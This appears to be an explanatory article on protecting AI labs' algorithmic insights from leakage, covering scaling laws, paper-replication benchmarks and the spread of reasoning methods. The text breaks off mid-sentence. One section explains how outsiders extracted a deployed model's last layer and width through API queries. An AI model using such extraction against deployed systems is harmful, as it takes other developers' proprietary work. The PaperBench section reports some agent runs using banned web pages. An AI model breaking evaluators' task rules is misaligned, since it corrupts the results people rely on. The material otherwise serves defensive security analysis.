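# Preventing leaks of techniques and ideas from AI research organisations

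## What an AI research organisation has to protect besides code

AI research organisations (the companies, university groups and public laboratories that develop AI systems) compete on methods as well as on money and computer chips, and many keep some methods secret. Knowledge leakage is the unauthorised spread of an organisation's ideas, whether deliberate or accidental. Preventing it involves both computer security and management, because the people who know the ideas use them every day, discuss them with colleagues and sometimes leave for a rival.

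An insider is anyone with legitimate access to an organisation's information, including contractors. Insiders at an AI developer work with four kinds of asset:

- code, the written instructions that train and run a model;
- data, the text, images and other material from which the model learns;
- model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which sit in one large file;
- algorithmic insights, the techniques, methods and pieces of design know-how that materially improve an AI system, in whatever form they exist.

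Code, data and weights are files, so an administrator can encrypt them, list the machines that hold them and record who opens them. An insight may be in a file too, but it may also be on a slide or come up in conversation, and thirty people may know it. Part of it may be tacit knowledge, which is skill and judgement that people have not written down and often cannot. An insight can qualify as a trade secret if it has value because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. An organisation that takes no such steps risks having no legal remedy if the insight leaks.

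### How RAND defines and sorts insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research institute RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that make AI systems materially better, for instance more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. The definition covers both the idea and its practical implementation. It excludes computing power, raw datasets and model weights, but includes new methods of cleaning data. It also excludes public knowledge such as backpropagation, the standard procedure by which neural networks learn from their errors, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation. A program that carries out a secret method is both code and an insight, but securing the program protects only one copy of the method.

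The RAND paper sorts insights by the stage at which they apply. Training-time insights improve a model before or during its main training. One example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Post-training insights improve an existing model. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better in use. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model drafts the next words and the large model only checks them.

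An organisation can use six properties to decide which insights to guard. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard an insight is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how much an adversary would want it.

- Size: one person can memorise a tuning trick, but a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines is hard to carry off.
- Access: a small team can keep some secrets to itself, whereas many techniques have to reach engineers and IT staff before they are any use.
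- Medium: an insight may exist in documents, source code, slides for the leadership or only in experts' minds, and each place invites a different kind of theft.
- Observability: anyone who uses a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, can notice the general idea. A subtle training trick may leave no trace.
- Transferability: some insights work across many models, tasks and kinds of hardware, and others fit only one.
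- Shelf life: this is how long an idea keeps its value before something better supersedes it or someone else rediscovers it, which may be weeks or years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, and participants in their expert workshop said that an idea like the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the same point about algorithmic secrets in March 2025, saying that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He added that people were surely trying to steal them and might be succeeding. Amodei was asking for government help against industrial espionage at the time,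 and he gave no example, so the price is best read as a figure of speech. Some valuable insights of this kind are now public, so his claim about their size is easier to check.

### One finding in five forms

A developer that trains a language model usually has a fixed amount of computation. It can use this for a bigger model, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers that become the weights), or for more training text, which developers measure in tokens, or pieces of words. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in computation into size, so that a developer with ten times as much would train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text.

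Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) came to a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. They tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an earlier one, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. The usual summary, repeated in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter.

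The mathematics explains why so much work fits in so short a sentence. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the loss L, a measure of the model's prediction error, as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are constants that come from fitting the experiments. The computation a training run needs is roughly C = 6ND. For a fixed C, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The experiments put α and β close together, and if they are equal the best ratio is D/N = (B/A)^(1/α). The budget C has dropped out, so the same ratio serves for every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the values that produce the familiar number: with α at about 0.35 and B at about 2.85 times A, the ratio is 20.

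If the finding had stayed secret, it would have existed in several forms at once. The protections in the table are among the measures in RAND's five insight security levels (ISLs), each matched to a stronger class of adversary than the one before.

| Form | What the finding looks like | Protections that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Two lines in a planning script: `N = sqrt(C/120)` and `D = 20*N` | Access by role, disk encryption, software that blocks copying |
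| Document | A memo with the graphs and the conclusion | Sensitivity labels, watermarks, a closed list of readers |
| Chat message | "Use 20 tokens per parameter" | Encrypted company channels, a ban on insecure ones, small groups |
| Memory | A researcher who knows the ratio | Limits on who learns it; afterwards training, confidentiality agreements and exit procedures |
| Outside inference | A model that is faster and cheaper than its quality would suggest | Limits on technical detail in publications and product interfaces |

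The two lines of code are enough to recover Chinchilla's size and training data almost exactly. Given Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, they return about 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Technical controls are best suited to ideas in the form of code, but they have gaps. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access to the codebase could show restricted material to staff who are not cleared to see it.

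A document reveals more than a sentence stating its conclusion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt by outside researchers to replicate part of the original Chinchilla work, reconstructed data from the plots in the published paper. A photograph of a slide with a plot on it could therefore reveal measurements as well as a conclusion.

Protection is weakest for information held in people's memories, and most of it has to come before they learn the information. Need-to-know rules give people only the information their work requires. Compartmentalisation divides secret knowledge into parts, each open only to a named group. Neither would have worked well for this finding, since anyone who helps set up a large training run is likely to see both the number of parameters and the number of tokens, and can work out the ratio between them. Once someone knows the ratio, the organisation depends on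 that person's discretion, including under elicitation, which means drawing out sensitive information through conversation that seems innocent.

Even an informal remark can point competitors towards a research idea. In 2021, the year before the Chinchilla paper, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman spoke at an informal online meetup with about 250 attendees, and afterwards had a written summary removed, as The Decoder reported. However, a later online post, *GPT-4 Predictions*, still records his remark that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3 but would use much more computing power. Under the 2020 rule, most of any extra computing power should have gone into making the model bigger. The remark fits the Chinchilla idea, though it does not prove that OpenAI had it, and it would have given an attentive competitor a reason to recheck the old rule.

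Outsiders can also find hints about a model's design in its published test results, outputs and response times, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Rivals might have worked out that Chinchilla was small for its quality, but they could not have worked out from its speed alone how much text it was trained on.

An idea can exist in several of these forms at once, and a gap in protecting any one of them is enough to leak it. For the same reason, the RAND report describes a whole security posture for each level of threat rather than matching individual controls to types of insight.

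The sentence does leave out some know-how. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues traced the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 rules to three details: how to count the computation in the network's last layer, how long to run the warm-up at the start of training, and how to tune the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) at different scales. A team deriving the rule for itself could get any of these wrong, but a team that had heard the rule could apply it without knowing about them.

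The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter has held up better as a benchmark than as a rule for training models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* still treats it as a durable guide after varying the assumptions behind it. But *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that many developers now deliberately go far past this ratio because a small model trained on a lot of data is cheaper to run.

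### How an organisation loses a secret

An insider may disclose a secret deliberately, for money, out of loyalty to someone else or on principle. They may also disclose it by accident, in a conference talk, over dinner or on a laptop screen on a train. Outsiders may infer it from a product or a publication. Another group may also discover the same idea independently.

Staff can prevent only the leaks that come from insiders, whether deliberate or accidental. An organisation can make its techniques harder to infer by publishing less, but customers can still examine the products they use. It cannot stop others from rediscovering its ideas. Hacking and burglary do not fit neatly into these categories, because an intruder needs no willing insider. Even so, the methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge to be within reach of the weakest attackers, such as using exposed passwords or badly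 configured systems, succeed mainly because of the defender's lapses.

It is often hard to tell afterwards which of these happened. Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI told American lawmakers that the Chinese company DeepSeek was copying the abilities of leading American models through distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. That would be a form of taking from outside. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* was less suspicious about DeepSeek's earlier R1 model. He could not rule out that R1 had learned from OpenAI's outputs, but other laboratories' attempts to replicate it suggested that DeepSeek's recipe probably worked without them. Neither account requires an OpenAI employee to have revealed anything.

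*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts a dispute in mathematics that is even less clear. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, accused OpenAI of foul play. His complaint accompanied a hastily published version of the pair's own results. Groups that work on related problems can reach similar results with or without a leak, so when an organisation finds that a rival has its idea, the resemblance alone is poor evidence that one of its staff talked.

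### Stolen insights and stolen weights

Someone who steals a weights file and has suitable hardware can run and adapt the model almost at once, without doing any of the research that produced it. But newer models will overtake the stolen one, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an adversary who obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors described it in public. The adversary would have gained no working model, but could have made any language model it trained afterwards much more useful.

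That advantage depends on having the computing power, data and skilled staff to act on the idea. The Chinchilla rule would have saved a large developer from building a model four times too big and from repeating the 400 training runs behind the finding. Someone with a single laptop could have done very little with it, except perhaps sell it. Many post-training and inference insights take fewer resources to use, because a small team can apply them to models that anyone may download.

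Model weights and insights also differ in size. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla's weights would fill 140 gigabytes, and an organisation can keep such a file on a few servers and watch for large transfers. It can't monitor insights the same way because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen is enough to convey some of them. Weights can also reveal part of the method used to produce them. Anyone with Chinchilla's file could count its parameters, though not the tokens it was trained on. The RAND report therefore treats protecting weights as the foundation and adds measures for insights on top.

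### Three senses of openness

An openness policy governs what staff may share with colleagues, what the organisation publishes, and what people who raise concerns may disclose. Debates about secrecy often treat these as one question, although an organisation can decide each separately.

Openness with colleagues matters mostly because it makes research more effective. Teams often need broad access to a training method to apply and improve it, so every restriction slows research or leads people to duplicate work.

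A company can publish its research on some subjects while keeping other research secret. In the same conversation in which he asked for help guarding algorithmic secrets, Amodei said that Anthropic had published all its work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, so that others could benefit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights an organisation should publish.

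Openness towards staff who raise concerns means that they can report danger or wrongdoing without fear of punishment. The RAND report lists whistleblower protection at the second of its five levels, where need-to-know sharing also begins, so it evidently treats the two as compatible. They often are, since an employee can report that a model failed a safety test without explaining how the company trained it. If a concern cannot be understood without the technical details, the policy has to name someone who is allowed to hear them.

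## Experiments on rebuilding a method from a description

If an organisation's idea leaks but its code does not, the damage depends on how much a recipient can rebuild from a description. Several groups have measured this. Most of their experiments use AI agents, language models that can write and run programs on their own, because agents are cheap enough to run on many papers. Agents are also a realistic stand-in for a rival's staff, since AI developers now delegate much of their experimental work to agents.

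### PaperBench

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. The organisers of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had selected the papers for special presentation. Each agent received a paper and a sheet of clarifications from its authors. It could search the web but could not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication. The researchers searched the logs for banned pages and gave a score of zero to the 10 of 646 runs that had used them.

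Each paper has its own marking scheme, which the researchers wrote together with one of the paper's authors. The scheme is a tree. At the top stands the paper's overall contribution, which branches into separate results and finally into small requirements that a marker can pass or fail. The 20 papers have 8,316 of these requirements between them. Some concern whether the code implements a step correctly, some whether the right experiment ran, and the hardest whether its result matches the paper. The score of any branch is the weighted average of the parts below it:

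S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose an agent meets half the requirements for a result with weight 2 and all the requirements for a result with weight 1. Its score is (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 3, or 67%, so an agent can score fairly well without reproducing the main finding.

Before marking, the researchers copied each agent's program to a fresh machine and ran it there, which made it easier to spot results that an agent had typed in rather than computed. A second language model then did the marking. Its F1 score against human markers was 0.83, where 1 means full agreement.

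The best agent in the main experiment, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored below 10%. Scores were low partly because most of the agents stopped early, believing they had either finished or met a problem they could not solve. When the researchers removed the option of stopping, o1 scored 24.4%, and with 36 hours instead of 12 it reached 26.0%. The papers contained the same information each time, so the first scores partly reflected how long the agents kept working.

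For comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning. The recruits made three attempts at each of four papers, and the researchers kept the best one for each paper. On the three papers with a full 48 hours of work, the humans scored 41.4% and o1 26.6%. o1 wrote a lot of code in the first hour and then hardly improved, while the humans started slowly and overtook it after about a day.

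Capable people who had the full paper, and the authors' answers to likely questions, needed more than a working week to get less than halfway. The 59% of marks they missed does not mean that 59% of each method was missing from the paper, because they had limited time and one graphics processor each. Starace and colleagues also do not expect even the original authors' code to earn full marks, because it is often incomplete or faulty.

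### How far agents have narrowed the gap

A year later, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran the full benchmark in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working in the company's coding tool Codex, averaged 29.45%. The researchers' own system, AiScientist, which has several specialised agents work from shared files, averaged 33.73% with a different model. GPT-5.5 scored 57% on a paper about adapting image models to new tasks but 1.5% on one about fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, so how easily a method can be rebuilt from its description depends heavily on the method.

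PaperBench also has a cheaper mode, in which the marker reads the agent's code but nobody runs it. o1 scored 43.4% in this mode in 2025. By August 2026 Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, listed 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The comparison is inexact because the markers were different models, but the rise is too large to be explained by that difference.

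Code that looks right may still fail to produce the result. Starace and colleagues found only a weak link between the two modes in o1's runs, with a correlation of 0.48. The line they fitted was

full score = 0.45 × code-only score + 0.05

which would turn 93% into about 47%. A line fitted to o1 may not hold for much stronger models, so this is a rough guess at where the full benchmark would stand today.

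*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) applied a stricter standard to 100 papers from a 2025 conference. An agent passed only if it ran its own experiment and reproduced one central result within a set tolerance. Where code, data and model weights were all public, the best agent succeeded on 41% of papers. It succeeded on 27% of papers released without weights and 12% of those released without code. Another agent reached 15% on the papers without code.

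| Test | What the agent had | What counted | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues, April 2025 | Paper and authors' clarifications | Share of requirements met after running the code | 26.0%, with extra time |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | The same | The same | 33.7% |
| Starace and colleagues, code-only mode, April 2025 | The same | Share of coding requirements met on reading the code | 43.4% |
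| Qwen, code-only mode, August 2026 | The same | The same | 93.0% |
| Salunkhe and colleagues, September 2026 | Paper and public data, no code | Central result matched within tolerance | 15% |

The best agents now available would probably do better than 15%. To save money, Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The agents they tested gave up early, and failed attempts used on average 29% of the available computing time. The most common error was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. A more careful agent could avoid these mistakes while working from the same paper. Humans have done much better, though slowly. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort by the researcher Edward Raff, which reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code.

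The two groups also contain different papers, so the released files may not explain the whole gap between 41% and 12%. Authors who release everything may write clearer papers or choose simpler methods. Even with code, data and weights, the best agent failed on most papers. For seven papers, the released files gave a setting that contradicted the text, so anyone working from the text alone would have used the wrong value without knowing it.

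The Decoder reported that Qwen3.8-Max, given a paper on choosing training data for reasoning models and no starter code, reproduced all six of the paper's main results. Over about five days it wrote 7,600 lines of code and ran 33 training jobs. It then tried 18 ideas of its own to improve on the results. This shows that an agent can rebuild a method from a paper, but it is weak evidence of how often one would succeed, because it is a single case that the model's makers chose to publicise.

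A much larger exercise gives a better idea of the average success rate. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in 2026 at which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 conference papers for the AI company Hugging Face. They confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266 (12%). Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

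Having to write the code thus does little now to stop a rival who has a good description of a method. Getting the reported result from that code still takes repeated experiments, and a rival who skips them can't tell whether a poor result comes from the method itself or from mistakes in their copy of it.

### Partial hints

A leak is rarely as complete as a published paper, which is written for strangers to follow. A remark at a conference or a photograph of a slide may leave out most of the method. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing how much this matters in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, because they varied the form of the hint and kept the task the same.

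In one study, researchers used a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed quality in the shortest time. Between June 2024 and May 2025, the volunteers cut the time from 45 minutes to less than 3. Each new record came with its full training program, so the researchers knew exactly which changes had made it faster. For each of 19 records, they gave an agent the training program and asked it to match the next record.

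Some agents received no hint. Others received pseudocode (an outline of the change in a form close to a program), a description in ordinary words, a short imitation research paper, or a combination of these. The measure was the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record)

If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9, it recovered half.

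With no hint, no agent averaged more than 20%. The best model on this test, OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered 40 to 43% with pseudocode, depending on how it searched for solutions. It recovered only 16 to 26% with a description in ordinary words, and 12 to 25% with the short paper. The highest figure, 46%, came from all three hints together, although in most set-ups adding prose to the pseudocode made o3-mini do worse. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced errors.

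These models are old, and newer ones would surely recover more. The difference between the forms of description is the more useful finding for an organisation deciding what to protect. A few lines of pseudocode on a whiteboard helped about twice as much as a verbal account of the same change. The Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter is one exception. A spoken sentence can convey all of it, because the recipient only has to put a number into an existing program. A new optimiser or a new way of arranging the network's computations has many more details to get wrong.

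Errors also build up. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues made o3-mini start each task from its own previous attempt instead of the true record. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. It recovered about 60% of the second when it started that task from the correct program. A rival that receives a series of hints and builds each reconstruction on the last could have the same problem, unless its engineers can find and fix the earlier mistakes.

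A hint may also lack the numbers needed to check a rebuilt method. In the tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, successful agents that had to rebuild a method compared the rebuilt part with a number from the paper before using computing time on it. Someone who has overheard the idea but not the results can't make that comparison. In this respect, experiments with published papers overstate how useful a hint is.

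In one respect, these experiments understate how much a leak could help a competitor, because none of them included a former employee who could answer questions that the paper didn't. A single answer about why a training run keeps failing may save weeks, and field studies of tacit knowledge suggest that personal contact matters a great deal.

### A bomb design from public information

A much older experiment tested whether a small group could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began the Nth Country Experiment in May 1964, naming it after whichever country might be the next to acquire such a weapon. The laboratory paid three young physicists, who had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons, to design an explosive "with a militarily significant yield". They could use only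 unclassified information, with basic computing and technical support.

The experiment ended in April 1967, after three person-years of work over two and a half years. The physicists had produced a design on paper, and weapons experts at the laboratory apparently judged it credible. Censors removed much of the summary report before its release, so outsiders cannot see the experts' reasons or how confident they were.

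Secrecy had not stopped a few able newcomers from reaching a plausible weapon design. The work took them roughly three person-years, which is little for a government with a weapons programme. Some people take the result to mean that secrecy about weapon design is useless, but it does not support that broader claim.

The physicists did not have to obtain nuclear material, manufacture parts or detonate anything, and no one found out whether their device would have worked. The weapons laboratory chose and supported the only team. No second team received a leaked hint, so the experiment could not show how much time a hint would have saved. It measured independent rediscovery more than leakage. The team also knew from the start that such weapons worked, which was itself valuable information.

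An engineer who reads a description of an AI training method can run a small version the same afternoon and correct it, whereas the physicists could not test a device at all. But a frontier training run (one at the scale of the most advanced models) needs an enormous amount of computing power, which even a good description does not supply, just as a bomb needs material that is hard to get.

### What queries to a deployed model give away

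Researchers have tested how much of a language model's structure outsiders can work out without a description, by sending the model questions and studying its answers. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They also worked out the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo (the number of values it passes from layer to layer), which OpenAI had not published.

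The reason is a fact of linear algebra. In its last step, a model turns a list of d internal values, h, into a score for every token it might produce next:

z = Wh

Here W is the last layer. The list of scores z has tens of thousands of entries but depends on only d values. The lists of scores therefore vary in only d independent directions, however many answers an outsider collects, and counting those directions gives the width. The outsider can also recover W from the same data, but only up to an unknown change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to make this harder.

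The width and the last layer are properties of the finished model, and many different training procedures could have produced them. They do not reveal how the developer cleaned the data, how long it trained the model or in what order it presented the material.

Ordinary software is more exposed to copying. Salunkhe and colleagues describe another 2026 benchmark, MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild whole programs from their behaviour alone, using a working copy they can query without limit. This is feasible because a rebuilt program only has to behave like the original, and the agent can check this at every step. A rival can copy a language model in a similar way by training on its answers, as in the dispute over DeepSeek. The rival may acquire some of the model's abilities, but it still has to work out for itself how to build the next model.

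### From a small replication to a frontier training run

These AI experiments are all small. Starace and colleagues gave each agent one graphics processor. Salunkhe and colleagues chose the experiment that needed the least computing to support each paper's claim, and left out anything that needed more than 96 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, it performs about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations in 96 hours. Training Chinchilla, a 2022 model, took about 4,000 times as many.

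Even within this narrow range, success became rarer as papers required more computing. Of 48 attempts at papers in the most demanding group, one succeeded. The agents had used only about 6% of the computing time available for that group, so they did not fail for lack of it. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that papers requiring more computing are also more complicated, because they more often require a full training run.

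A method that works on a small model may also stop helping on a large one. Zhao and colleagues point out that some improvements from the speed contest later proved useful for training much larger models, most notably the optimiser Muon. Establishing this took separate experiments. Running a single small model would not reveal the optimiser-tuning problem behind the two conflicting scaling rules.

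A hint that a leading laboratory uses a technique in its largest runs is unusually valuable to a rival, because the laboratory has already paid to find out that the technique works there. Someone who hears only that fact may learn more than someone who has read a detailed paper about the same technique on a small model. The public literature may offer fifty promising ideas, and the expensive part is finding out which of them work at scale.

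### Knowing what failed

Most of the work behind a method is not visible in the final version. Chen and colleagues recorded one run in which AiScientist worked for 23 hours on a program for detecting insults in text. Of its 74 rounds of experiments, 18 produced a new best result. The other 56 used time and computing power but added nothing visible to the finished program.

Knowing about those failures can save a team nearly as much time as knowing the answer. Suppose a team has ten plausible ways to fix a problem, exactly one of which works, and each test takes a week. Finding it by testing in random order takes 5.5 weeks on average. If someone names the right one, confirming it takes one week. If someone instead names eight that don't work, two remain, and the average is 1.5 weeks. The list of failures saves four weeks, compared with four and a half for the answer.

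The complete recipe is still more useful than knowledge of failed approaches for copying one method exactly. Knowing why eight approaches failed becomes more useful when the recipient has different hardware or data, or wants to go further than the original, because a recipe for one model may not fit the next, while the reasons for the failures can help guide several later projects. This advantage disappears if the failures were specific to the first laboratory's equipment, or if its engineers wrongly rejected a good idea.

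There is little direct evidence on how much records of failed attempts help a team rebuild a method. Chen and colleagues removed the shared files in which their agents kept plans, results and diagnoses of failures. The agents' PaperBench score fell by 6.41 points, and the share of tasks that earned a medal in a set of machine-learning competitions fell by 31.82 points. Most of the harm came in the later rounds of improvement, when an agent has the most earlier work to build on. But the files recorded successes as well as failures, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would give one team the final recipe and another the list of failed attempts, then set both a slightly different problem.

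If negative results are this useful, a rule that protects only successful methods leaves valuable information unprotected. Read literally, the definition of an insight that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use excludes failed experiments. Researchers may also feel free to discuss these failures, since "we tried that and it did nothing" hardly sounds like a secret.

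## How quickly ideas spread between AI organisations

A leaked idea saves the recipient the time needed to discover it independently. Saving a rival a month matters far less than saving it five years, which may decide who leads the field. Estimating a secret's value therefore requires knowing roughly how fast methods are improving and how long other groups usually take to catch up. Researchers have measured the speed of improvement from hundreds of published models. The evidence on catching up comes mostly from individual cases and studies of people who change jobs.

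### Measuring algorithmic progress

Training methods are usually compared by how much computing power they save. One method is twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered test results for more than 400 models. For 231 of these, they had all the data they needed: the publication date, number of parameters, amount of training text and a score on one of three standard collections of text.

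They then took the Chinchilla formula for a model's loss and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and the rates a and b come from fitting the formula to the data. If a 2020 model does as well as a 2018 model with twice the parameters, the fit attributes the difference to better methods. Because a training run takes about 6ND computation, the two rates add up to one rate for computation. On this estimate, the computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4.5 to 14.3 months, and people often quote the estimate without it.

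The method cannot easily separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger computers, because the two arrived together. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could cut the estimated progress by a factor of about ten. The estimate also leaves out everything after the main training, such as fine-tuning and prompting.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure the same progress experimentally by training small models with and without the period's main inventions. Most of the inventions each cut the computation needed by less than half, and their combined gain was little more than a third of the product of their separate gains. Even after adding other studies' estimates for improvements they had not tested, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain in small models, compared with Ho and colleagues'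 figure of about 22,000-fold for the period.

Most of the difference seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest quality, and 29 times as much to reach a higher quality. Extrapolating this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a gain of a factor of 352 from switching to transformers. Multiplying this by 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 for the remaining changes gives a total of about 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 a year.

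That is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the measured slope becomes a large one at 2023 budgets. The two studies' results also differ less than their headline rates do. Gundlach and colleagues compare their rate of 2.1 times a year with 2.83 for the earlier study, but a 22,000-fold gain over the same eleven years works out to about 2.5 times a year.

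### What a year's ideas are worth in money

If the computation needed halves every eight months, a training run that costs K today would cost this much after m months of progress:

cost = K × 2^(−m/8)

If the cost of a training run halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, over twelve months. A run costing $280 million would then cost about $100 million. This estimate depends heavily on how fast costs fall.

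| Rate of progress | Factor per year | Cost of the $280 million run a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, fast end of the interval | 6.3 | $44 million |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8 | $99 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | $133 million |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end of the interval | 1.8 | $157 million |

This calculation treats the cost of a run as proportional to its computation, so it ignores salaries, data and failed runs. It also assumes that the rate from 2012 to 2023 still holds and that the recipient can use every improvement immediately.

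One organisation's secrets account for only some of the factor of 2.8. Ho and colleagues measured progress across the whole field, mostly from published papers, and a rival can get those improvements by reading them.

The saving also shrinks if the rival would soon have found the ideas anyway. If a leak brings a set of improvements four months early, the factor is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, and the $280 million run costs $198 million. The rival saves $82 million on a run it starts immediately, and nothing on one it starts four months later.

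A single idea can contribute as much as a year of average progress. Ho and colleagues calculated that the Chinchilla rule alone cuts the computation needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. That would save $140 million to $210 million on a training run that would otherwise cost $280 million. Amodei's remark about secrets worth $100 million in a few lines of code is therefore arithmetically plausible, at least for the rare idea of this size.

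### Who gains most from a leak

Such ideas are rare. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other changes each gave a gain of less than a factor of 1.5. Both big ideas were published, so the record provides little evidence of how large the gains from secret ideas have been.

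An organisation can't easily tell in advance which few of its ideas will be valuable. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefit grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test, and could even make a small model worse. A company that ranks its secrets by early results could leave the most important one unprotected.

Dependence on scale also changes which recipients matter. For models trained with about 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount by current standards, Gundlach and colleagues put a decade of algorithmic progress at perhaps a factor of 20, less than the gain from better chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the extreme case with a pair of formulas. The conventional assumption is

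C = A × T

where C is an index of capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training. If progress helps only those with enough computing power to exploit it, the formula becomes

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose two developers both have algorithms (A) at 100, but one has a T of 10 and the other a T of 1,000. If A rises to 1,000 for both, the smaller developer gains nothing and the larger one becomes ten times more capable. On this model, a leaked method does a great deal of competitive harm if it reaches a well-funded rival, but none if it reaches only a university group.

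However, the same work suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because their budgets were growing and they were looking for such methods. If so, there may be good small-scale methods that few people have looked for, and leaking one could help a small group considerably.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models are the best recent example of a secret method that spread quickly. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the change from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation, although reasoning models cost more to run (cited in Gundlach et al.).

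OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through a chain of thought before answering. It also published graphs showing that the model's accuracy in a mathematics contest rose with more training and with more time to think. It did not reveal the learning algorithm, the training problems or how it rewarded the model. Users saw only a summary of the chain of thought, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the full version.

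DeepSeek showed a preview of a similar model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, it released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 together with a paper that explained the method. DeepSeek had given its existing base model problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and each answer received a reward, r, mainly for being correct. The training then compared each answer with the others in its group:

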